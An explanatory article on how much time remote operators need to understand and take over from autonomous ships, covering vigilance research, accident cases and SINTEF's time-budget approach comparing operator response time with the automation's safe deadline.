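# How much time remote operators need to understand and override autonomous systems

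## What happens when a remote operator takes over

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted this voluntary code in 2026. Plans for such ships usually keep a remote operator in reserve. This qualified person works in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which staff can operate some or all of its functions. A takeover occurs when the operator assumes control from the automation. Its success depends heavily on how long the operator needs to understand what is happening and act, and on how long the situation at sea allows.

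Remote control of ships is older than the code. Japan studied it between 1982 and 1988, according to *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface*. The rocket-launching platform L/P Odyssey ran with no one aboard during launches from 1999 to 2014. The first large study of uncrewed merchant ships was MUNIN, a European Union project that began in 2012.

Marit, an electric ship that carries goods across the Oslofjord for the Norwegian grocery company ASKO, was built to cross without a crew. In mid-2026 it was still awaiting final approval and had two people on board who could take control if necessary, according to the research institute SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. One person ashore already does the chief engineer's work for Marit, its companion Therese and the container ship Yara Birkeland, in a trial that began in February 2026, according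 to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. That person supervises machinery, and the technology company Kongsberg points out that this job already involved a lot of monitoring. The navigator is due to move ashore next and the captain after that, so nobody in the shore centre yet has to steer Marit out of trouble alone. Other operators have gone further. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, by Haagensen (2026), an executive of the survey company Ocean Infinity, describes coastal surveillance in which several vessels, possibly with nobody aboard, work under one shore centre whose staff intervene when required.

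How a takeover goes depends greatly on what the operator was doing just before it. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person steers and the software carries out commands, from a supervisory loop, in which the software steers and the person monitors. Supervisors may be backup operators, who follow the ship and judge for themselves whether to step in, or passive-control operators, who stand by until the system calls them (*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, 2025). Either may oversee several ships. Porathe, who took part in the MUNIN project, writes in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023) that its researchers envisioned one operator for six ships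 on the open ocean and fewer ships per operator in complex waters.

### From the first sign of danger to the ship's response

The time available to respond starts running when a danger arises, often before anyone has noticed it. Suppose Marit is halfway across the fjord and a motor yacht on its port side is on a collision course. Either the ship's sensors and software must detect the yacht and classify it as a threat, or the operator must see it. The software may detect the yacht late or misjudge its course, and the operator may be looking at another ship. SINTEF describes screens that show only the most critical information in normal running, so that one crew can follow several vessels, and that switch to a fuller view when a ship runs into difficulty. The operator may therefore never see an early sign that is too faint to trigger the switch.

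If the software detects the danger, it sends an alert ashore. The operator has to notice the alert and work out which ship and which system it concerns. Cheng and colleagues include failure to identify an alert's source among the errors they collect from earlier research. Two ships may also run into trouble at once. For that case, SINTEF's article describes transferring responsibility to another crew, which adds a handover between people to the one between software and operator.

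Then the operator has to get to the controls, which may mean turning a chair or crossing a building. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) gives rough estimates of how long this takes, including the time to grasp the situation: under 10 seconds for an operator already overseeing the operation, under two minutes for one busy with other tasks in the centre, and under ten minutes for one who is elsewhere and possibly asleep. The estimates are based on experience with conventional shipping, and the 10-second figure may be optimistic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports that early experiments with inland vessels suggest a takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

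Once at the controls, the operator has to build situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which IMO's definition also follows: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the operator first perceives a yacht on the port bow, its speed and its heading. The operator then understands that the collision regulations oblige the yacht to give way and that it has not done so. Finally, the operator projects that the two vessels will meet in about three minutes unless one of them turns. An operator can fail at any level, for example by seeing the yacht but not understanding the danger because they assume it will turn.

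Taking over is harder from a distance. A navigator on a bridge can feel the hull move, hear the engines and turn round to look astern, while an operator ashore feels no motion and sees only what the cameras show. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* lists low bandwidth, high data costs and remote sensory input as the handicaps of operating a merchant ship from land. Porathe is more concerned that operators who seldom intervene lose their skills and their "ship sense", a seafarer's feel for the vessel. After a long quiet spell, they may be unable to detect a problem, interpret it and intervene in time, a state human-factors researchers call being out of the loop.

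However, Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first three-ship shift, said that it felt almost like standing on the bridge, WorkBoat365 reports. He also said that it worked because of dialogue with the crews aboard, which would not be possible with an uncrewed ship.

Once the operator understands the situation, they must decide what to do, which may be to leave the automation alone. The collision regulations give no numerical threshold for this decision. As Porathe notes, they call for action "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship. Complexity slows the decision and can also make it worse. Cheng and colleagues warn that people doing a complex task may miss information they need.

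The command then has to travel back to the ship. Link delay is the time that pictures, data and commands take to travel between the vessel and the operator. It affects a takeover twice, because the operator acts on a picture that is already old and the command takes more time to arrive. A ship at ten knots covers about five metres a second, so one second of delay matters beside a quay but hardly at all in open water, where the other steps take far longer. A link that drops out can stop the takeover altogether. Risk research has paid little attention to this. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly dealt with communication with the shore centre.

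Finally, the ship itself needs time and space to turn or stop. According to Cheng and colleagues, the operator keeps steering until the hazard has gone or the risk has fallen to an acceptable level.

### Who starts the takeover, and how much the operator takes over

A takeover is requested if an alert from the automation prompts it, and unprompted if the operator alone decides to step in. The distinction matters because the automation can fail without any internal sign of failure. The operator then gets no alert and has to notice the problem as well as respond to it. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied a particularly difficult case of this. Engineers design autonomous vessels to leave their planned route when the sensors detect a hazard, so a sudden turn may be a response to a real hazard or to a faulty reading. The two can look alike on a screen ashore,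 and the operator has to tell them apart while there is still time to correct a mistake.

IMO defines override as taking over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation. Porathe also uses the word for setting aside a single automated decision. The two acts require different things of the operator. Under what Fjørtoft and Rødseth call direct remote control, the operator controls the ship's systems and the automation does not intervene. Under indirect remote control, the operator changes the plan and the automation carries out the change.

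An operator may do even less, and only judge a plan that the software has produced. Porathe sketches a display that recommends a manoeuvre, offers alternatives for the operator to click on, and counts down the time until the ship carries out the recommendation. The operator can veto the manoeuvre, but it goes ahead if nobody responds, whereas a system that waits for approval would do nothing. Judging a plan should be quicker than composing one, but approving it without situation awareness adds no safety. There may also be no plan to judge. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* includes cases in which the system detects a problem but proposes nothing, and cases in which only the operator detects it. That leaves manual steering, but Porathe doubts that operators who have long lost their ship-handling skills could manage it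 fully, and suggests that they set a heading and a speed instead.

### Available time, required time and the margin

Available time runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. It already accounts for how slowly the ship responds, because a ship that needs a long distance to stop reaches that last moment sooner. Required time is how long a person needs to notice the danger, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide and act. The margin is the available time minus the required time, and if it is negative, the person acts too late to prevent harm.

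Available time and required time must be measured from the same moment before one is subtracted from the other. Say that Marit has 180 seconds between the first sign of the yacht's approach and the last useful moment to turn, and that the software takes 40 of them to raise an alert, leaving 140. An operator who needs 90 seconds, including link delay, has 50 to spare. A colleague who has just been absorbed in another ship and needs 150 is ten seconds late. These numbers are invented, but required time does vary between people and between occasions, so the slowest operator can run out of time even when the average operator has a comfortable margin.

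The starting point is often debatable too. Porathe recounts how the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019. Between five and nine that morning, its generators had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, and each cleared within seconds. The next alarm came at 13:37 and the blackout at 13:58. The crew had 21 minutes to prevent the blackout if we count from the afternoon alarm and hours if we count from the morning ones, though few people would have read those first alarms as the start of an emergency.

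Response times vary between operators and from day to day, so Fjørtoft and Rødseth define two limits for designers to plan around. The maximum response time (T_MR) is the longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline (T_DL) is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the operation safe without a person in a given situation, and it must be longer than T_MR. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this focus on time. When people took over a simulated passenger ferry, the available time affected their performance more than task complexity, advance warning, boredom or experience did.

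### What the ship can handle, and what happens beyond that

Designers set limits beforehand that determine whether the automation needs a person. The operational envelope describes what the whole ship system, including people, can safely do. IMO suggests limits on wind, visibility, current, traffic density and link delay, among other things. An operational design domain is narrower and covers the conditions under which one automated function is designed to work.

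Suppose Marit's automatic collision avoidance works only when visibility exceeds three nautical miles, the value used in a hypothetical example in *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025). Suppose also that the ship's envelope allows it to sail in thicker fog as long as a remote operator steers. If visibility falls to two miles, collision avoidance is outside its operational design domain, but the ship is still inside its envelope as long as the operator steers. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the link then fails and there is no crew aboard, nobody can steer, and the ship has left its envelope.

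A ship that cannot stay within its operational envelope must enter a predefined fallback state. For Marit, this might mean stopping and holding position away from the main traffic. In Braga and Fjørtoft's scheme, the ship first requests assistance and then calls for direct control, so that a person has a chance to solve the problem before fallback. Fallback has its own risks, since a stationary ship is an obstacle to others. Fjørtoft and Rødseth prefer the term "minimum risk condition" to "fail to safe" because nobody can always guarantee safety in that state.

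### Three views of where safety should come from

One view is that a person must be able to take control immediately, because the software will miss some failures that only a human can catch. Another is that the machine must warn early enough for even a slow operator to get ready, so that safety doesn't depend on someone watching constantly. A third is that the machine must stay safe even if nobody responds, because links fail and people sometimes respond too late.

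Designers can combine these, but the views differ on where the main burden should fall, and the choice between them depends partly on evidence. That includes evidence on how long people need, how much longer the slowest need than the average, and whether software can detect that it is approaching its limits in time to warn anyone. It also includes evidence on what information helps an operator understand a situation faster without making a wrong plan look right. Regulators have to decide whether the rules should state a number of seconds or minutes, or whether each ship's designers should have to show that their own figure is long enough.

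## The view that a person must be able to take control at once

Some failures produce no alert. Suppose Marit's position sensor drifts by a hundred metres while its readings still look plausible. Software that relies on that sensor won't detect the error, and the only person who could notice in time is someone already comparing the radar picture with the chart. Such failures are the main argument for keeping a competent person continuously ready. Better alerts weaken this argument but don't remove it, because designers can only write alerts for failures they have thought of.

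Software can also mask a fault by compensating for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, that automatic control can correct for the effects of a failure until it is too late to recover. The accident investigator Barry Strauch gives an example in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). A Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, then sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a spiral dive, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. Investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the dive by taking manual control as soon as the engine failed.

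A person who is already watching also needs less time to take control. Fjørtoft and Rødseth roughly estimate ten seconds, compared with up to ten minutes for someone who is not watching.

Another argument for this view concerns responsibility, since it would be hard to blame a master for a collision that he or she had no way of stopping. Under the MASS Code, one human master answers for the ship's safe operation at all times, from the ship or from ashore, and should have the means to intervene. IMO also says that remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation. The trade journalist Paul Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, calls the master's ability to intervene a hard condition, though the whole code is voluntary for now. Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code also leaves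 civil and criminal liability open.

### Who argues for it

Seafarers state this view most clearly. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute's magazine, Captain Aly Elsayed argues that any ship carrying people needs a master on board, who may do little in normal operation but must have the authority and tools "to take over at any time". Elsayed's reasons are that help is far away on the open sea, that links to shore are still unreliable, and that people who share the danger take more care. Elsayed would allow exceptions near the coast, where rescuers are close.

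The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) took a similar view of trials. In its *Comments and proposals for interim guidelines for MASS trials* (2019), the federation wanted trial ships to keep meeting the existing rules, partly so that they would have a backup if the new system failed.

Some flag states share part of this caution. Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission to IMO, lists the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom as co-sponsors, along with the ITF, the Nautical Institute and the shipmasters' federation IFSMA. An IMO working group had already supported in principle the idea of one master for several ships. The draft proposes that IMO postpone that idea until after the voluntary code is in use and keep existing manning principles until then, but it does not call for one operator per ship.

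Commercial operators have reason to want the opposite, since much of the saving comes from one person watching several ships, as in the trial with Marit. IMO's code allows this, but it gives an example in which the assumptions behind a centre's approval to control one ship may need to be reviewed if a second is added.

### How long people can keep watching

The argument from unannounced failure only works if the person watching notices the failure. During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers on long patrols missed more submarines as their watches went on. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised to find out why. People watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one step a second. They had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in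 a hundred movements.

People who watched for two hours missed more of the skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low, a decline Shalev calls drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council, reports a decline of about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and a slower decline after that. According to the same review, the decline in later experiments with other tasks was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

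Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50. People therefore missed many signals even at the start. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a test in which 52 people watched a simulated radar screen with 16 targets for two hours, with ten signals each half-hour. They became significantly slower to detect signals, and for a remote operator that delay would add directly to the required time.

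Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. A person's sensitivity may fall, so that signals and non-signals become harder to tell apart, or the person may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting anything. The measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that signals and non-signals make. Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third, that people may have stopped looking, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two. The answer matters in a control room because a clearer display would do little to help an operator who is thinking about something else.

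It is unclear how well these findings apply to ships. Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment, while a ship that drifts off course stays off course for minutes, and longer signals are easier to detect. But his volunteers had 36 signals an hour, while a remote operator might wait weeks for a serious failure, and people are more likely to miss signals that are rare.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that monitoring for rare abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that automatic alarms have to do it. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong, because people in them still caught at least half the signals. An operator who catches half of the failures that set off no alarm is useful, but a ship's design should not depend on the operator catching them all.

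People who are neither tired nor bored can still miss things when they are busy with one task and have left another to automation. Strauch describes three airliners whose pilots failed to notice that the autothrottle, which controls airspeed, was no longer holding the speed they had chosen. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 slowed from the intended 144 knots to 107, too slow to stay in the air, and nine people died. At San Francisco in 2013, the autothrottle had switched to a mode that did not control speed, and the only sign was a small visual cue. These pilots were busy landing and had left the speed to a system that normally controlled it, and a remote operator could easily do the same with a ship's heading.

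### The hardest task with the least practice

Bainbridge's larger argument is about what operators face after they notice a problem. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the rare and awkward situations and takes away the easy everyday work that used to keep them in practice.

Manual skill is the first to fade with disuse. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner when they take over, even though something is wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control.

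Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Remote operators could also come to lack hands-on skills. IMO wants them to hold seafarers' qualifications, but flag states may count work in a remote operations centre as sea service when they renew a certificate. A certificate could therefore stay valid long after its holder last handled a ship.

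An operator who has to act at once also has very little information about the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, apply much the same reasoning to warships. They argue that automation tends to fail quickly and in complicated situations, so the person on standby has to take over at the worst possible time. In their view, designers who rely on such a person may be setting them up to fail.

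### Having control and understanding the situation

IMO's code calls for a means of override that lets a person take control immediately, and the older SOLAS convention on safety at sea has a similar rule for autopilots (regulation V/24). "Immediately" can refer to how soon the person has control or how soon they understand the situation. Equipment can meet the demand in the first sense, since pressing a button takes less than a second, but it cannot make the person understand the situation that quickly.

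The loss of the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui off Samoa in October 2024 shows that a crew can have the means to take control without realising that they need to. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the ship did not respond properly to a turn at about 6.15pm. The crew thought that the thruster controls had failed, but the autopilot was still on. They tried to stop the ship, which accelerated instead and hit the reef at about 6.17pm. For some 12 minutes nobody realised that the autopilot was the problem, and the crew disengaged it at 6.27pm. The crew were on the bridge of a ship with 75 people aboard, so distance did not cause the delay. However, the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) found deficiencies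 in the training and qualifications of key people.

Taking control quickly can make things worse. Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings in the navigation system, so the ship wandered to either side of its course. They handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship's turns grew larger, the mate switched to manual steering, as operators are generally told to do when something looks wrong. He didn't know the cause, and his steering made the ship swing more and more widely. It heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

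The two senior officers then ran back and steadied the ship, although they did not know the cause either. A person can therefore sometimes act before fully understanding a problem, provided they can steer well enough to stop it getting worse. Bainbridge similarly suggests that operators can "buy time" with manual responses practised until they need no thought, but only when the failure leaves enough time to respond. If a failure would unfold within a few seconds, she thinks the plant should not be built without a reliable automatic response.

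### Ways to keep an operator ready

Shorter watches have the best experimental support. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance in Mackworth's test. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which pauses of only 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of reactions. But somebody has to watch the ship during the break. A relief who needs a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the situation can't usefully take over every half-hour, so short watches would need overlapping shifts or two people who both follow the ship throughout.

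Another approach is to give the operator worthwhile work. IMO asks for watchkeeping duties that maintain attentiveness, but the evidence on which duties do so is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which people missed signals throughout, but their performance hardly declined over several hours. In another study, watching three displays instead of one made performance start to decline from the first signal. Busywork probably does little to keep people attentive. Bainbridge observes that people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

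Giving operators real control seems to work better. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Bainbridge therefore suggests a short period of manual control in every shift. Frizell and Weir go further and would avoid the standby role. Either the operator would stay in control with help from the automation, or designers would trust the automation to work without human intervention and accept occasional failures. Keeping the operator in control answers most of the objections to this view, but it gives up much of the reduction in staff that makes autonomous ships attractive.

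Training can help with detection as well as steering. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals do better later, even when signals have become rare. That is a reason to fill simulator sessions with far more faults than operators will meet at work. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, and Strauch doubts that practice on one fault carries over reliably to a similar one. He cites the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline in Michigan, for which the controllers were unprepared because their simulator training had become routine. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, suggest that training and procedures, like automation, can add to the problem they are supposed to solve.

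A second operator may not catch the first one's mistake. In the pipeline case, the controllers took the alarms for a harmless gap in the flow of oil and twice restarted the pumps. They called in their supervisors, who accepted the explanation, and the mistake lasted more than 17 hours. None of the three pilots in the cockpit near Amsterdam noticed the falling speed in time. On the cruise ship, however, the arrival of two more officers ended the swings. A second person probably helps most if they look at the instruments before hearing what the first person thinks is wrong, though none of these accidents tested that.

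## The view that the machine must warn early enough

An operator may not need to stay alert for weeks if the ship can call them back in time. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, advise against having one person continuously monitor one ship on which nothing happens most of the time. They would let the operator do other work until the automation raises an alert. Rødseth and his colleagues at SINTEF have developed a way to check whether the alert comes early enough.

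### When an operator may leave the controls

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) compares two times for a given operational scenario, such as a night passage in open water. T_MR is the longest time the operator will need to be ready to act, and T_DL is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe on its own.

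Suppose the automation alerts the operator at time zero. The operator is ready by T_MR at the latest, and the automation keeps the ship safe until at least T_DL. The condition for safe absence is therefore T_DL > T_MR, which ensures that the operator is always ready in time. This guarantee holds only if both figures are worst cases.

T_MR starts with the alert, but Fjørtoft and Rødseth count T_DL from the moment the automation detects a potential problem, so any delay before the alert must be subtracted from T_DL. T_DL must also end while the ship still has room to turn.

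Each function on a ship has its own deadline, and the shortest one sets T_DL for the whole ship. If collision avoidance can operate without help for 21 minutes but a fault in the engine's cooling leaves only five, the ship's T_DL is five minutes.

Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define four degrees of automation and four degrees of human control:

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
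|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL is zero | None: T_MR is infinite |
| 1 | Partial: T_DL is above zero, but the system cannot calculate it | Available: T_MR is more than about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: T_DL is above a value the system can calculate | Discontinuous: T_MR is more than about 1 minute |
| 3 | Full: T_DL is infinite | Continuous: T_MR is about zero |

The 20-minute figure is for a crew who are asleep and have to get to the controls, and the one-minute figure is for someone who is awake but busy with another task. Both are rough, and the real values depend on how the ship or control centre organises its work.

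A ship may move between several combinations of automation and crew attendance on one voyage. On a calm night it might run on constrained automation with the crew in bed, and in port on low automation with someone continuously at the controls. Low automation with nobody at the controls is impossible, because the automation cannot do the absent operator's work.

### From partial to constrained automation

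The important step in the table is from partial to constrained automation. Partial automation may be very capable, but it can't calculate how long it will stay in control, so the operator has to judge whether it is safe to walk away and for how long. Constrained automation can calculate its deadline and alert the operator at least that long before a person has to take control. The operator can leave without continually wondering whether to go back only if the system can do this.

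Rødseth and Wennersberg illustrate the difference with an ordinary autopilot that does the same job in three situations. On an empty sea, it can steer alone, provided the operator knows the way ahead will stay clear for long enough. Among other ships, someone has to keep checking that the autopilot is still safe. If engineers connect it to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, the operator can leave again.

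In *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, Rødseth (2018) concluded from this that more advanced automation generally saves no crew if its limits are unknown, because somebody still has to be ready at short notice. Rødseth therefore recommended that designers in most cases choose constrained automation, which lets each person in a control centre monitor more ships.

To calculate the deadline, Fjørtoft and Rødseth divide an operation into states, such as "following the track" and "avoiding a collision", and estimate the minimum time each will last. They then add up these times along every path from the present state to fallback. The smallest total is T_DL. If one path involves an approaching ship and takes 12 minutes, and another involves a steering fault and takes five, the operator has five minutes.

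The sum can't be calculated if a path includes a state that the software might not be able to handle. This is typical of artificial intelligence, where nobody can say beforehand whether the system will find a solution or how long it will take. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that designers either limit how long the software may try before it alerts the operator, or give the whole state to the operator, who then has to supervise. Once designers have done this for every such state, every remaining state has a known deadline. Fjørtoft and Rødseth call the result constrained autonomy, because the designers have deliberately limited what the automation may do alone.

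Choosing the thresholds takes some care. In an example from Rødseth's *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface*, the crew need ten minutes, but the alert may not come until the ships are five minutes from their closest approach, and fallback begins when they are one minute from it. If neither ship changed course or speed, the crew would have only four minutes. The ship's own evasive manoeuvres would have to gain the other six, or the alert would have to come at 11 minutes instead of five.

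### Whether the crew may sleep

Suppose a cargo ship's crew want to sleep through a night on the open ocean with nobody ashore as backup, and their T_MR is 20 minutes. The ship's radar detects other vessels at 12 nautical miles, and someone must act before a vessel comes within 1.5 nautical miles. These figures are assumptions, but the arithmetic would be the same for any ship.

The other vessel can come 10.5 miles closer before the deadline. In a head-on meeting, the closing speed is the sum of the two ships' speeds. At a closing speed of 30 knots, this takes 10.5 ÷ 30 = 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes. That is just above T_MR, so the crew may sleep.

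If two ships close at 40 knots, a sleeping crew has less than 16 minutes to get ready to act, which may not be enough. In the worst case the crew would need 20 minutes, and the ships would meet after 18. The highest closing speed at which this crew could sleep is 31.5 knots. To sleep at 40 knots, they would need to detect other ships at nearly 15 miles.

An operator who is awake and needs only a minute can be alerted much later. At a closing speed of 40 knots, the ships come two-thirds of a mile closer in that time, so an alert at three miles would be enough.

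The crew have to settle all this before they go to bed, when the other ship may still be over the horizon. They can't use its actual speed, so they have to plan for both the fastest ship they could plausibly meet and the one hardest to detect. If the radar picks up a small fishing boat only at four miles, a closing speed of 20 knots leaves seven and a half minutes. A radar that takes two minutes to confirm a contact also reduces the 21 minutes to 19.

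Rødseth and Wennersberg say only that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea, in fair weather and with a good long-range radar. *Learning to Swim* (2021) describes B ZERO, a project that aims to leave the bridge of a crewed ship without a watchkeeper for eight hours. Engineers already sleep while on call for unattended engine rooms, but they don't have to respond to other ships' sudden turns.

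### The case for a time budget

The approach makes it clear who is responsible for what. Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, points out that the levels of automation used for cars don't define exactly when the driver needs to take over, except at the highest level, where the driver never needs to. On a ship that follows the time budget, either the operator or the automation is in control at any moment, but not both. The operator has to be able to return within T_MR, and the automation has to give at least that much notice. An inspector could check these requirements separately, by waking the crew in a drill and by running the software through simulated encounters.

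It also makes the software easier to test. Nobody can try every combination of ships, weather and faults, and some dangerous encounters are so rare that nobody has met them. Rødseth's 2018 paper suggests limits, for example on the number of nearby ships and their distance, that leave the rarest cases to a person. Testers can then concentrate on situations inside the limits and on whether the software detects in time that it is about to leave them. Such limits would be especially useful for deep learning, where designers can't say in advance what the software can do. It isn't yet clear how easily designers can find the right limits, though Rødseth thinks it may be fairly easy for object detection, where they can specify the weather and the size of the object.

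A ship could also change routes more easily. Five of the six approval guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues reviewed call for the area where the ship will sail, so a move may mean repeating much of the approval. The researchers propose approving the ship for a range of conditions instead, such as traffic density and depth of water under the keel. In their example, they reduce the 20 legs and port operations of a return voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim to six general cases. Approval for a new route would in principle need only proof that its conditions fall within those six cases.

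Ships suit this approach better than cars. Most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, so operators can have minutes to respond, and a ship is valuable enough to justify paying for a control centre.

The claimed benefit to operators has much less support. Rødseth suggests that people will trust automation more appropriately if it consistently alerts them in time, and that they may suffer less from being out of the loop. In 2018 he wrote that neither he nor his team had studied this, and in a later chapter he leaves it to human-factors specialists to test. An operator who returns after hours of other work has avoided the tedium of watching but knows less about the situation than someone who has followed it, so T_MR has to be long enough for them to catch up.

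### Where the two times can be wrong

The deadline is a prediction, and other ships can make it wrong. Rødseth and colleagues accept that a control system can model rocks, weather and visibility, but say it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. They treat this as a reason to keep a human operator, but it also makes T_DL hard to predict. If a ship due to pass safely four miles away turns towards the sleeping crew's vessel, and the closing speed is 30 knots, the crew have five minutes before it is within 1.5 miles.

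They reply partly by restricting when the automation may be in charge. In their design, the software prompts the operator to intervene if traffic becomes too dense, and it keeps control in the meantime. They also hope for rules that suit automation better and for ships that exchange more information. Until then, a cautious designer could assume that any nearby ship might turn the wrong way. That would make T_DL a true minimum, but it would also wake the crew for many ships that would never have come close, so in practice the crew could sleep only when the sea was nearly empty.

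T_MR is harder to defend, because people have no true maximum response time. Someone may sleep through an alarm, fall on the stairs or be too ill to come. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer called them. For emergencies, the average answer was about three minutes and the longest was ten. For routine calls, the longest was 30 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes allowed for a sleeping crew. The sample was small and the captains were answering from memory, so the real extremes could be longer.

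The captains also had a colleague to brief them. When they recalled their most stressful call, 27 of 37 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms that way. On a ship with nobody on watch, the operator would have to learn the situation from the alarms and displays alone. Response times from crewed bridges may therefore be too short to use as T_MR for such a ship.

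SINTEF's own figures have varied as well. In 2020, Fjørtoft and Rødseth estimated that an operator who might be asleep would need under ten minutes, half the figure that Rødseth and colleagues gave a year later. Rødseth and Wennersberg think an operator in a control centre would very likely need less than a minute. They rely partly on an experiment in which car drivers needed about seven seconds, although they acknowledge that understanding a situation at sea is a different process.

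Rødseth and colleagues treat T_MR as largely determined by a company's procedures, such as where people sleep and what else they may do on duty. If the operator still arrives too late, the ship starts a fallback manoeuvre when T_DL expires. This is sensible, but it means the warning alone doesn't make the ship safe. Probability methods estimate how often the operator would be late, so they don't need to find a maximum.

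A failed sensor can make the deadline wrong. Suppose heavy rain cuts the radar's range from 12 miles to six and the software doesn't detect the change. It still calculates that the crew will have 21 minutes at a closing speed of 30 knots, when they would really have nine.

Rødseth and colleagues include the ship's technical condition in the operational envelope, so losing a sensor can put the ship in a different state with a shorter deadline. Fjørtoft and Rødseth add that sensors on land could help calculate both times, which would give coastal ships a partly independent check. Neither measure helps with a fault that the software can't detect, like the drift in Marit's position sensor, and an operator away from the controls won't notice it either.

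### How the idea has developed since 2023

Rødseth and Wennersberg now describe T_DL as the minimum time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it won't need the operator. They call the conditions in which a person may be absent the "constrained autonomy domain". This domain is smaller than the operational design domain because the automation has to alert the operator while it can still handle the situation.

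For example, suppose collision avoidance works in fog down to a visibility of three miles, visibility is falling by a mile every ten minutes, and the operator needs 20 minutes. The alert has to come while visibility is still at least five miles. Between five and three miles the automation works as well as before, but an operator at the controls must stay there and one who is away must return. Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that autonomy has no levels. In their view, the operator either can trust the automation to manage without attention for long enough or has to stay at the controls.

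Porathe proposes varying T_MR with the operator's workload. A control centre would schedule its staff at different "operator readiness levels" during a shift, and the automation would adapt to the response time that the current level implies. An operator who takes on five more ships would then get earlier alerts from each of them. This would account for planned differences in readiness, but not for an operator who is less ready than the schedule assumes.

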